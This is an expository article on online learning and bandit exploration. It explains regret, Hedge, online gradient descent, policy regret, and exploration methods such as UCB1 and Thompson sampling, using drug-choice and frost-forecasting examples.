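# Online learning and active exploration

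## What online learning is and why its training is never complete

Online learning is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that must act while they are still learning. Such a system faces situations one at a time, chooses an action in each, observes some of the results, and adjusts before the next situation arrives. "Online" here means that the data arrive as a stream, not that the system uses the internet. The theory developed over several decades in game theory, statistics, information theory and computer science, and companies now use its algorithms for tasks such as recommending news articles.

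In the most familiar form of machine learning, developers train a model on a set of examples, test it on examples they held back, and then put it to use. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, co-author of an earlier standard textbook, explains in his 2026 foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019) that online learning interleaves training and testing. The algorithm must make a prediction before it can update its model on the outcome. Training therefore has no set end, and the learner's early mistakes count against it like any others.

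### The protocol, round by round

Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, return throughout to a doctor who treats a stream of patients, with the doctor standing in for an algorithm. Take a hospital program that must choose among three antibiotics, A, B and C, for patients with the same kind of infection. Each round $t$ has four steps:

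1. The program receives a description $x_t$ of the patient: age, medical history, vital signs.
2. It chooses an action $a_t$, here one of the three drugs.
3. It receives feedback, here a reward $r_t$ of 1 if the patient recovers within a week and 0 otherwise.
4. It updates, which means that it takes account of $(x_t, a_t, r_t)$ and revises its way of choosing before patient $t+1$ comes in.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. "Give B to patients over 65 and A to everyone else" is a policy. A policy may also be random, such as "toss a coin between A and B". The program revises its policy in step 4.

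The program's score is the sum of its rewards over all rounds, so failing a patient in the first week lowers the score as much as failing one in the third year. The sum is hard to judge on its own because some streams of patients are sicker than others. Theorists therefore compare it with what a fixed policy would have scored on the same patients and call the shortfall *regret*.

One way to update is to use Bayes' rule. A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives each hypothesis before any data arrive. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis given the data so far. Suppose the program considers only two hypotheses about drug B, that it cures 75% of patients or that it cures 25%, and its prior gives each a probability of 0.5. A recovery is three times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, so one recovery raises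 the posterior for the first to 0.75. A second recovery raises it to 0.9. If the next patient fails to recover, it falls back to 0.75. The posterior after each patient becomes the prior for the next, and no finite number of patients will bring it to exactly 0 or 1.

### How batch learning differs

In batch learning, the learner receives its whole sample at once, such as the files of 10,000 past patients, fits a rule to it, and then applies the rule to new patients. The standard theory assumes that past and future patients are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution. Under that assumption, simply picking the rule that fits the sample best is close to the best possible strategy.

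Online learning drops the assumption and allows the cases to come from any source, including an opponent who picks them to cause errors. The obvious strategy can then fail badly, as Foster and Rakhlin show with a small example. In each round the outcome is 0 or 1, and the learner predicts whichever has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. If the outcomes run 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the learner makes 100 errors in 100 rounds, while always predicting 1 would have produced only 50.

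Better algorithms avoid this problem without assuming anything about where the data come from. A good online algorithm can also be turned into a good batch learner by running it once through a sample of independent draws and averaging the predictors it produces. The proof requires a convex loss function, meaning one that curves upwards or is straight. The alternating sequence shows that a good batch learner does not always make a good online algorithm.

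Real patients are neither drawn independently from a fixed distribution nor chosen by an adversary. The argument for the pessimistic theory is that it covers everything in between, including processes too complicated to model. A learner that acts always faces one such process, because its earlier choices affect the data it collects. According to Cesa-Bianchi, researchers use whichever theory has the better tools for the problem, and the two are not rivals.

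### Why the training stays incomplete

Data are finite, to begin with. Even in the friendly world of batch learning, a sample only narrows down the truth. If a learner picks the best-fitting of $N$ candidate rules on $T$ independent examples, with losses between 0 and 1, then Foster and Rakhlin prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ its expected loss exceeds that of the best candidate by no more than

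$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}{T}}.$$

With 1,000 candidate rules and 95% confidence, this margin is about 0.046 for 10,000 patients, or nearly five extra errors per hundred patients. For a million patients, it is 0.0046. Each hundredfold increase in data shrinks the margin tenfold, but it never reaches zero. In a stable world with few options, it eventually becomes too small to matter, so a learner could reasonably stop at some point if finite data were the only problem.

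But conditions can change after training. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs in a system's training data and those it meets later. If the hospital opens a children's ward, the program will face patients unlike any in its files. Or the patients may look the same on paper, but their bacteria have grown resistant, so the old records about drug A are now misleading. In online advertising and network routing, too, the reward of an action can drift over time. A system that has stopped learning cannot adapt to such changes by itself. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik criticized current AI for this in a March 2026 paper. According to the summary in The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, all the learning happens before release, and human engineers have to gather new data and rebuild the model when conditions change.

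The third reason would apply even if the world never changed and there were always more patients. The program records what happened to the patient who took drug A, but not what would have happened to that patient on B or C. If B fails for the first two people who receive it and the program drops it, the record on B will stay at two failures however many more patients the hospital treats. More data gathered the same way cannot fill this gap, because the learner's own choices created it. Finding out whether B works better than those two cases suggest requires prescribing it again.

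### What the learner gets to see

How badly that third problem bites depends on the feedback, and the theory sorts learning problems accordingly, roughly from easy to hard.

Under *full feedback*, the learner sees how every available action would have done. For example, an investor who bought one share can look up the prices of all the others the same evening. This is rare in medicine, where the learner usually gets *bandit feedback* and sees only the result of the action it took. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, because a gambler learns only what the chosen machine paid. Cesa-Bianchi illustrates the difference with a program that must assign one of ten labels to each item. The program has full feedback if it then learns the correct label. Under bandit feedback it learns only whether its own answer was right, so a wrong answer leaves nine candidates.

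For a learner with $A$ actions, the number of rounds needed to come within a given distance of the best single action grows in proportion to $\ln A$ under full feedback and to $A$ under bandit feedback. With 100 drugs to choose from, $\ln A$ is about 4.6, so bandit feedback requires roughly 20 times as many patients, ignoring constant factors.

Sometimes the learner must pay to see a result. Suppose the hospital sends its patients home, and only a follow-up test can show whether the infection has cleared. The program must then decide which drug to give each patient and whether to pay for the test. Labels given only on request do not fit neatly into the order of difficulty, because the answer may contain more information than bandit feedback. For example, a specialist might name the best of the three drugs. In a related setting, the learner's action determines whether it gets feedback. Cesa-Bianchi's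 example is a spam filter whose users comment only on mail that reaches the inbox, so the filter is never corrected when it wrongly blocks a legitimate message.

In all these settings one patient's treatment leaves the next patient as they were. The hardest kind of problem gives that up. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a model in which each action yields a reward and also changes the state that the agent faces next. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution, a reward distribution for each state and action, and a transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which is the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the condition that this chance depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The value of a policy $\pi$ over $H$ steps is the expected sum of rewards along the way:

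$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\right].$$

Suppose a patient with a stubborn infection visits a doctor four times. A strong antibiotic at the first visit may clear the infection, or it may breed resistant bacteria that leave the doctor with no effective drug at the third. Judging the antibiotic by how the patient feels the next morning would miss this. If the patient is well after the fourth visit, the program has to work out which of its four decisions led to the recovery. It also has many policies to choose from. With three drugs, three possible states of health and four visits, there are $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ policies that fix in advance what to prescribe in each state at each visit. A plain bandit problem, by contrast, is an MDP with a single state and a single step.

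### Online learning and its neighbours

MDPs are the standard setting for *reinforcement learning*, the study of agents that learn from reward how to act over many steps. Classical online learning is narrower. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) defines it as stateless, meaning that an action affects only the current round's payoff, and lets the learner observe the payoffs of all actions. In a wider sense, online learning is any learning in rounds where every round counts towards the score. This includes reinforcement learning if the agent's early mistakes count, but often they do not. AI companies train language models with reinforcement learning before release, on practice tasks that a thousand copies of a model can attempt in parallel, as Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes. A failed attempt uses some computing time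 but harms nobody.

*Continual learning* means updating a model over a long series of new data or tasks, with an emphasis on keeping what it learned before. Training a neural network on new material changes the same weights (the network's stored numbers) that hold its older knowledge, and that knowledge can vanish abruptly. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. They first saw it in small networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, it is no less of a problem in large language models.

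*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trains a language model on 20 facts, one at a time, and checks as the series grows whether the model can still use every earlier fact to answer questions. An online learner, by contrast, is scored on what it does in each round as it happens, so forgetting something that never matters again doesn't lower its score.

For comparison, the same researchers leave the original model unchanged and write the relevant fact into its prompt. This is *learning within a prompt*, also called in-context learning, in which the model adapts to the text in its prompt without changing its weights. The four-step protocol does not specify where a learner must store its updates, so a model that tries something, reads the error message and changes its approach within one session fits the description of an online learner. The model loses what it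 learned when that text is gone, unless something saves it as notes for a later session.

The leading models of late 2026 rely mostly on notes to retain what they learn in use. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes agents that carry lessons forward in text files, which software places in their context. Even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Developers update weights from use only in limited cases. The code-editor company Cursor retrains its coding model on user interactions and produces a new version every five hours, while Google's "sleep" method for moving what a model picks up in use into its long-term weights is still research on small open models, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce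 It*.

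## Regret as a measure of learning

Suppose a town must decide every evening whether to grit its roads. A program reads the forecasts of several weather models and predicts frost or no frost. The next morning the thermometer shows which models were right, including those the program did not follow, so the program has full feedback. Its *loss* is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Most of the theory uses losses instead of rewards, so smaller totals are better.

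After $T$ rounds, the learner's regret is

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a_t) \;-\; \min_{a} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(a),$$

where $a_t$ is the learner's choice in round $t$ and $\ell_t(a)$ is the loss that choice $a$ brings in that round. Here each $a$ stands for following one particular model every night. If the program errs on 60 nights of the year and the best single model errs on 45, the regret is 15, or about 0.04 a night. A *no-regret* learner is one whose average regret per round goes to zero, or below it, as $T$ grows. It can go below zero because a learner that switches models at the right moments may beat every one of them.

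### Why the comparison is with one fixed choice

A raw count of errors is as hard to judge here as it was for the hospital, since some winters are harder to predict than others. Comparing the program with the best choice for each night also fails, because those choices, made with knowledge of the future, would never be wrong. If frost were as unpredictable as a coin toss, every program would err on half the nights on average, however well it was designed. The best fixed choice is a compromise, since it is made with hindsight but must use the same model every night.

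Orabona arrives at this measure from statistics. When outcomes are drawn independently from one distribution, the best strategy is a single fixed prediction, so the distance from it is a natural measure of success. Regret makes the same comparison without the assumption about where the outcomes come from. Orabona concedes that a single fixed choice is then no longer an obviously good competitor, but it remains useful in many settings and is the simplest to analyse.

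The idea of regret is older than machine learning. According to Orabona's history, the statistician Leonard Savage introduced it in 1951 but disliked the word "regret" because he found it too emotional. John Milnor seems to have suggested the name that same year. In 1957 James Hannan extended the idea from single decisions to a series of games and designed a randomized algorithm whose average regret approaches zero as the number of games grows.

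### When one expert is always right

Researchers call each source of advice an *expert*, even if its advice is bad. Suppose the town has 1,000 models, and one of them never makes a mistake, but nobody knows which. The program drops each model at its first mistake and follows the majority of those that remain.

*Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) gives a short proof that this works. Whenever the program errs, at least half of the remaining models have also erred and are removed, so after $m$ mistakes at most $1000/2^m$ models remain. The perfect model always remains, so $1 \le 1000/2^m$, which gives $m \le \log_2 1000 \approx 9.97$. Since $m$ is a whole number, the program makes at most 9 mistakes, for any weather and any number of nights. Doubling the number of models raises this limit by only one mistake. The name "halving algorithm" comes from *Learning Quickly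 When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988), which studies learners that respond to one example at a time.

Perfect models are rare, and without one the halving algorithm would eventually drop every model. A gentler version gives each model a weight of 1, multiplies that weight by a factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1 each time the model makes a mistake, and follows the weighted majority. If $\beta = 1/2$ and the best model makes 100 mistakes, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound limits the program to 264.

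That is more than twice the best model's total, and no deterministic rule can guarantee a factor below 2. With two models, one that always predicts frost and one that never does, an adversary who knows the rule can choose the weather so that the program errs on all $T$ nights. One of the two models errs at most $T/2$ times. To guarantee a smaller factor, the program has to randomize, so that an adversary may know its probabilities but not the result of tonight's draw.

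### Hedge

The standard randomized method is Hedge, also known as multiplicative weights. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, introduce it with a gambler who divides his stake at each horse race among friends according to how well they have done. The algorithm starts with a weight $w_i = 1$ for each of $N$ experts and repeats four steps:

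1. Turn the weights into probabilities, $p_i = w_i / \sum_j w_j$.
2. Follow expert $i$ with probability $p_i$, or give expert $i$ that share of the stake.
3. Observe every expert's loss $\ell_i$, a number between 0 and 1. The learner's own expected loss is $\sum_i p_i \ell_i$.
4. Multiply each weight $w_i$ by $e^{-\eta \ell_i}$.

The *learning rate* $\eta$ sets how much a loss reduces an expert's weight. With $\eta = \ln 2$, a loss of 1 halves the weight. If three friends start with weights of 1 and lose 1, 0 and 0.5 in the first race, their weights become 0.5, 1 and about 0.71, so their shares of the next stake are 23%, 45% and 32%. Step 3 needs the losses of all the experts. Under bandit feedback, the learner would have to estimate most of them, which would increase its regret.

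The proof follows the total weight $W$ and bounds it from both sides. Let $L_H$ be Hedge's total expected loss and $L^*$ the total loss of the best expert. At the end, $W$ is at least the best expert's own weight, $e^{-\eta L^*}$. On the other side, an inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding guarantees that in each round $\ln W$ changes by at most $-\eta$ times Hedge's expected loss in that round, plus $\eta^2/8$. Since $W$ starts at $N$, adding up the rounds gives

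$$-\eta L^* \;\le\; \ln W \;\le\; \ln N - \eta L_H + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L_H - L^* \;\le\; \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

If Hedge does badly, the total weight must shrink, but it cannot shrink below the weight of the best expert. A small $\eta$ makes the learner slow to abandon bad experts, which the first term on the right measures, while a large $\eta$ makes it overreact to single rounds, which the second term measures. Setting $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$ makes the two equal and gives

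$$\text{Regret}_T \le \sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\ln N}.$$

For 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, $\eta$ is about 0.061 and the bound is about 152, or 0.015 per round. Freund and Schapire's original bound, $\sqrt{2T\ln N} + \ln N$, is 308 for the same case. The tighter constant is from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, who also show that it cannot be improved in general.

Some regret is unavoidable. If the weather and the predictions of all 100 models were fair coin tosses, every learner would average 5,000 errors in 10,000 rounds, but the luckiest model would make only about 4,875. No learner could have known in advance which model that would be, so any guarantee that covers all sequences must allow a regret of about 125 here.

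The guarantee improves when one of the models is good. If the town knew beforehand that the best model's total loss would be 100, a suitable $\eta$ would lower the bound to about 35. If the town doesn't know $T$, it can shrink $\eta$ each round, which gives a looser bound of about 304 in the standard case. This bound holds no matter when the town stops counting.

### Gradient descent on convex losses

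Hedge picks from a list, but many decisions are quantities. Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, considers a learner that must choose a point before it sees the cost function for that round, like a factory that fixes its output before it knows what the goods will be worth. The remedy is *online gradient descent*. After each round, the learner moves its choice a little way downhill on the cost it has just seen:

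$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t - \eta\, g_t\right).$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient (the slope) of the loss $\ell_t$ at $x_t$, and $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest allowed point if the step overshoots the boundary. *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting* (Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan, 2004) credits Zinkevich with proving that regret then grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. Orabona shows that if no two allowed points are more than $D$ apart and no gradient is longer than $L$, the step size $\eta = D/(L\sqrt{T})$ guarantees a regret of at most $DL\sqrt{T}$.

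The proof needs the losses to be convex. A convex curve never dips below its tangent, so for any fixed competitor $u$,

$$\ell_t(x_t) - \ell_t(u) \le g_t \cdot (x_t - u).$$

Whenever the learner does worse than $u$, the downhill direction therefore points at least partly towards $u$. The learner starts no more than $D$ away from $u$, and each such step brings it closer, apart from a small overshoot. Without convexity, the slope at one point gives no information about a deeper valley elsewhere. The losses of neural networks are not convex in their weights, so this theorem does not apply to training them.

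Gradient descent also keeps regret low on alternating sequences, like the one on which the learner who always predicted the more common outcome did badly. In Orabona's version, the learner picks a number between −1 and 1, and after the first round the losses alternate between $x$ and $-x$. Repeating the best choice so far then gives a regret of at least 9,998 over 10,000 rounds, against at most 200 for gradient descent. On easier problems, a less cautious method can have a better guarantee. If the learner guesses numbers between 0 and 1 and the loss is the squared error, guessing the average of the past numbers keeps regret below $4 + 4\ln T$ over $T$ rounds, or about 41 for 10,000 rounds, while the general bound for gradient descent is again 200. Orabona warns against trusting tests on fixed datasets in place of a proof, because such datasets are not adversarial. Adam, a popular method for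 training neural networks, fails on certain sequences of losses, for example.

### Thresholds on a line

The halving bound depends on the number of rules, so it gives no guarantee for an infinite class. Much then depends on where the data come from, as a simple infinite class shows. Each rule in the class predicts frost if the evening temperature is below $\theta$, and at least one value of $\theta$ always gives the right prediction.

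The threshold is easy to learn from a random sample. After $n$ independent evenings, the program picks any threshold between the warmest evening that led to frost and the coldest that did not. It can misjudge a new evening only if the temperature falls into that gap. That requires the new evening to be the closest of all $n+1$ to the true threshold on its own side. The chance of this is at most $2/(n+1)$, or about 0.2% after 1,000 evenings.

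An adversary who chooses the evenings can make the program err every night. It starts with 0°C, waits for the prediction and declares the opposite. If it has declared frost, the true threshold must be higher, so it asks next about 5°C. If it has declared no frost, it asks about −5°C. It keeps halving the remaining interval, so some threshold always fits all its answers. Randomizing the predictions does not prevent this kind of failure, because the adversary can settle each answer by a coin toss. The program then errs on half the nights on average, while the best threshold in hindsight never errs. Regret grows in proportion to $T$, so no learner is no-regret for this class.

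The *Littlestone dimension* measures how long an adversary can keep forcing mistakes. The adversary's plan can be drawn as a tree. Each branching point is a question, with one branch for each answer, and every path from top to bottom must agree with at least one rule in the class. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree of this kind. If some rule in the class is perfect, the best deterministic learner makes exactly that many mistakes in the worst case. A tree of depth $d$ has $2^d$ paths, each needing a different rule, so a class of $N$ rules has a dimension of at most $\log_2 N$. The class of thresholds on the whole line has infinite dimension.

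The adversary needs unlimited precision to win. A thermometer that reads in tenths of a degree can distinguish only 202 thresholds between −10°C and 10°C, and the halving algorithm makes at most seven mistakes on them.

### What low regret leaves out

Regret is relative to the comparison class. If each of 100 models errs on at least 40% of nights, a program with an excellent regret bound may still err on 41.5%. Adding better models to the class can fix this, and it raises the bound only slowly because the bound depends on $N$ only through $\ln N$. For example, if the town worries that the best model will change at some point, it can treat every plan of the form "follow model $i$ until a certain night, then model $j$" as an expert. With 100 models and 10,000 nights there are about 99 million such plans, yet the bound only doubles, from 152 to 303. Computing time is the larger obstacle, and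 much of the research on large classes is about how to avoid storing all those weights.

A low average can hide rare large errors, so a regret bound alone does not establish safety. An average regret of 0.01 over 10,000 rounds could come from a shortfall of 0.01 in every round or from 100 complete failures. As the number of rounds grows without limit, the effect of any finite number of disasters on the average shrinks to zero. The bounds above also assume that no loss exceeds 1. If the loss on an icy night can reach 1,000, the Hedge bound rises a thousandfold to 152,000, even if the loss on nearly every night is 1 or less. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that some of this increase is unavoidable, because with losses up to $M$, an adversary can force a total loss of order $M \ln N$ on any learner even when one expert has no loss. The halving algorithm's nine mistakes may fall on the nine worst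 nights of the decade, so its mistake bound does not ensure safety when a single mistake can be irreparable.

### When the world reacts

A forecast doesn't affect whether frost occurs, but people respond to what a learner does. Regret leaves out these responses because it measures how much better another choice would have done against the same moves by the opponent. In *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, de Farias and Megiddo use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to show how misleading this can be.

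In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Let mutual cooperation pay 3 points each and mutual defection 1 each, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Whatever the opponent does, defecting pays more in that round. The opponent here plays tit-for-tat, which means that it cooperates first and then copies the learner's previous move. Over 100 rounds, two simple learners fare as follows:

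| Learner | Points earned | Best fixed choice against the same opposing moves | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 104 | 104 | 0 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 500 | 200 |

The learner that earned almost three times as much has the higher regret. Its regret is 200 points because the calculation assumes that tit-for-tat would have kept cooperating even if the learner had defected in all 100 rounds. Hedge would also learn to defect, because defection looks better in every round and so keeps gaining weight.

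De Farias and Megiddo's algorithm follows each expert for longer and longer stretches and judges it only by the rewards the algorithm received while following that expert. This gives the opponent time to respond to a cooperating expert by cooperating, so the algorithm can learn to cooperate.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, changed the measure itself. They let the loss in round $t$ depend on the whole history of actions, $f_t(a_1, \dots, a_t)$, and define *policy regret* as

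$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)\right] - \min_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(a,\dots,a).$$

Policy regret instead compares the learner's score with what it would have scored if it had played $a$ from the start and the opponent had reacted to that. The defector's policy regret is 196 points and the cooperator's is 0.

Policy regret is the better measure, but it is harder to keep low. Arora and his co-authors describe an adversary that looks only at the learner's first action. If that action was wrong, the learner takes a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever it does. Ordinary regret is zero, since no other action would have helped in any later round, but policy regret grows in proportion to $T$. Every learner has an adversary of this kind, so no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against all adversaries.

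Guarantees on policy regret are possible again if the opponent's reaction depends only on the learner's last $m$ actions, as tit-for-tat's does with $m = 1$. The learner can then hold each action for a block of rounds and update once per block, using the average loss. The previous block's action affects the opponent's reaction only in the first $m$ rounds of the new block. For a bandit learner with a fixed list of actions, this gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$, where ordinary regret would be of order $\sqrt{T}$. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 464 compared with 100. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) reports that Dekel and colleagues proved in 2014 that no algorithm can improve on this order under bandit feedback.

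A game in the 2018 paper shows that a player cannot always keep both kinds of regret low. A player who has chosen the same action in the last two rounds earns ½ for repeating it and 1 for switching, but after switching earns nothing until two consecutive actions match again. Repeating one action forever is the best plan, so it has no policy regret. Its ordinary regret is very high, because in each round a different action would have earned twice as much.

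The conflict disappears when both players use no-regret algorithms that are *stable*, meaning that a change in the opponent's last few moves barely changes their next move. Hedge is stable, and Arora and colleagues prove that two players using such algorithms also have low policy regret. Tit-for-tat is not stable, since one changed move reverses its reply. Low policy regret for each player does not guarantee a good result for both. Two Hedge learners in the prisoner's dilemma gradually settle into mutual defection, and neither could gain by cooperating, because the other would go on defecting. Each then gets about 1 point a round, when mutual cooperation would have given them 3.

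## The trade-off between exploring and exploiting

Hedge and the halving algorithm require the result of every option, including those not chosen. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only the result of its own choice, so it must sometimes pick an option that looks worse to find out whether it really is. *Exploration* means taking an action partly to learn from its result, and *exploitation* means taking the action that currently looks best.

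The *multi-armed bandit* is the simplest form of the conflict between exploring and exploiting. A learner has $K$ options, called arms, and picks one each round. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the design of ethical medical trials as the original application, and web search, pricing and radio networks as some of the later ones.

Suppose a learner plays one of two arms in each of 10,000 rounds. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and arm B with probability 0.5; otherwise the reward is 0. The arms could be two drugs, with a reward of 1 standing for a cure. The learner doesn't know either probability. Always playing A would yield a total reward of 6,000 on average. Each play of B yields 0.1 less on average than a play of A, so the expected regret is 0.1 times the expected number of plays of B, or at most 1,000.

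### How a greedy learner gets stuck

A *greedy* learner always plays the arm with the best average so far. Suppose it first tries each arm once. With probability $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, A pays nothing and B pays 1. A's average is then 0, while B's average always stays above 0 because it includes that first payment. The learner never plays A again and loses 0.1 in nearly every round, or about 1,000 in all. This case alone adds about 200 to the expected regret.

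The true figure is higher. If both arms fail at first and the learner breaks ties with a coin toss, it settles permanently on the first arm to give a reward, which is B in 5 cases out of 11. Counting these runs raises the chance of getting stuck on B to about 0.29 and the expected regret to about 290, even without the runs in which both arms give a reward at first.

Many runs go well, though. With probability 0.3, A gives a reward and B doesn't, and the learner then stays with A for ever, with a total regret of 0.1. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes this pattern as linear regret with a large variance. "Linear" means that the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so a greedy learner lacks the no-regret property.

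Foster and Rakhlin trace the failure to partial feedback. If the learner could see the reward A would have given each round, A's average would recover no matter which arm the learner played. Researchers who test language models on bandit tasks look for the same failure, which *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) calls a "suffix failure".

### Exploring on a schedule

The simplest remedy is *explore-then-commit*, which plays each arm $N$ times and then plays the one with the better average for the rest of the game. With $N = 275$, exploration adds 27.5 to the regret, and the roughly 0.9% chance of committing to B adds about 8.4. The total is about 36, which is very good.

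But 275 is the right number only because the gap between the arms is 0.1, which the learner doesn't know. If B's mean reward were 0.58, the same 275 trials would pick the wrong arm almost a third of the time. Slivkins derives a choice that limits regret whatever the gap, $N = T^{2/3}(\ln T)^{1/3}$. Here that means playing each arm about 973 times, which loses about 97 in expected reward. The guaranteed bound on regret is of order $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithms.

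*Epsilon-greedy* spreads exploration over all the rounds. In each round, it plays a random arm with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise plays the arm with the best average so far. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about 1,000 of the 10,000 rounds are random and half of those go to B, which lowers the expected total reward by about 50. The exploration continues at the same rate long after the learner has enough data to know which arm is better, so over a million rounds the loss would be about 5,000.

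The learner can therefore shrink $\varepsilon$ over time. If $\varepsilon$ falls in proportion to $t^{-1/3}$, the guarantee matches that of explore-then-commit, and the learner need not know $T$ beforehand. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) proves that a faster decline, in proportion to $1/t$, makes regret grow only with $\ln T$. The rule again needs a lower bound on the gap. Even if the learner knows that the gap is 0.1, the smallest setting with a simple guarantee makes it play at random for the first 1,000 rounds and about 2,300 more times later, which adds about 165 to its regret.

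Tuning the rule by trial and error works much better. In experiments on seven sets of arms, Auer and colleagues found that the rule, when well tuned, almost always had the lowest regret. But they gave it the true gap and searched for its other parameter separately for each set of arms. When the rule was poorly tuned, its performance usually degraded fast.

### Why optimism works

The same paper introduces UCB1, which needs no knowledge of the gap. "UCB" stands for upper confidence bound. The learner plays each arm once and from then on always plays the arm with the highest index,

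$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the arm's average so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the learner has played it, and $t$ is the round. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the learner plays the arm and grows slowly while the arm waits.

Suppose that after 1,000 rounds the averages are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. If the learner has played B 100 times, the indices are 0.72 for A and 0.87 for B, so it plays B. If it has played B 300 times, the indices are 0.74 for A and 0.71 for B, so it plays A.

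The proof is short. The bonus is large enough that an arm's average very rarely strays from its true rate by more than the bonus. As long as neither average does, A's index is at least 0.6, and B's index is at most 0.5 plus twice B's bonus. The learner plays B only when B's index is the higher one, which requires

$$0.6 \le 0.5 + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_B}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n_B \le \frac{8 \ln t}{0.1^2}.$$

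At $t = 10{,}000$ this comes to 7,368 plays of B, or a regret of 737. The rounds in which an average strays too far add less than 1.

A learner with an overly optimistic estimate of an arm will pull that arm and get data that corrects the estimate, but a learner with an overly pessimistic estimate, like the greedy learner's estimate of A, avoids the arm and so misses the only data that could correct it.

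In practice UCB1 does much better than its guarantee. If the averages stay near 0.6 and 0.5, the two indices are equal in round 10,000 when B has been played about 880 times, which suggests a regret of around 88. Successive elimination, which Slivkins covers alongside UCB1, has a similar guarantee but can behave very differently. It alternates between the arms until their confidence intervals no longer overlap, then drops the worse one. With the interval widths in his proof, that takes about 7,400 plays of each arm, so over 10,000 rounds it would usually alternate to the end and finish with a regret of about 500.

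### Thompson sampling

In 1933 William Thompson proposed a Bayesian method for choosing treatments in clinical trials. The learner keeps a posterior for each arm's reward rate. In each round it draws one value from each posterior and plays the arm with the higher value.

For arms that pay 0 or 1, the arithmetic is easy. A learner that starts with every rate equally likely has, after $s$ payments and $f$ failures, a posterior called Beta$(1+s,\,1+f)$, whose mean is $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. Updating means adding 1 to one of the two numbers. Four rounds might go like this:

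| Round | Draw for A | Draw for B | Play | Result | Posterior for A | Posterior for B | Chance of playing A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | – | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.41 | A | 0 | Beta(1, 2) | Beta(1, 1) | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.55 | B | 1 | Beta(1, 2) | Beta(2, 1) | 1/6 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.81 | B | 0 | Beta(1, 2) | Beta(2, 2) | 3/10 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.44 | A | 1 | Beta(2, 2) | Beta(2, 2) | 1/2 |

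After round 2, A has one failure and B has one payment, which is the record that traps the greedy learner. Thompson sampling still plays A next with probability 1/6. It always plays each arm with the posterior probability that the arm is the best one, so it explores less as evidence accumulates, without needing a schedule.

Foster and Rakhlin prove that the expected regret is at most $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$, or about 118 for two arms and 10,000 rounds. This is an average over pairs of arms drawn from the learner's prior, so it is not a guarantee for the particular pair 0.6 and 0.5. Their proof shows that a round with high expected regret must also be informative about which arm is best, and the learner can gain only a limited amount of this information. Information-directed sampling uses this link between regret and information to choose actions.

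### How low regret can go

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower limit on exploration. It covers every learner whose regret grows more slowly than any power of $T$, whatever the arms' rates are. The condition excludes a learner that simply plays A every time, which would have no regret here but would do terribly if B were better. For the two arms here, the expected number of plays of B must eventually be at least

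$$\frac{\ln T}{D}, \qquad D = 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.6} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} \approx 0.0204.$$

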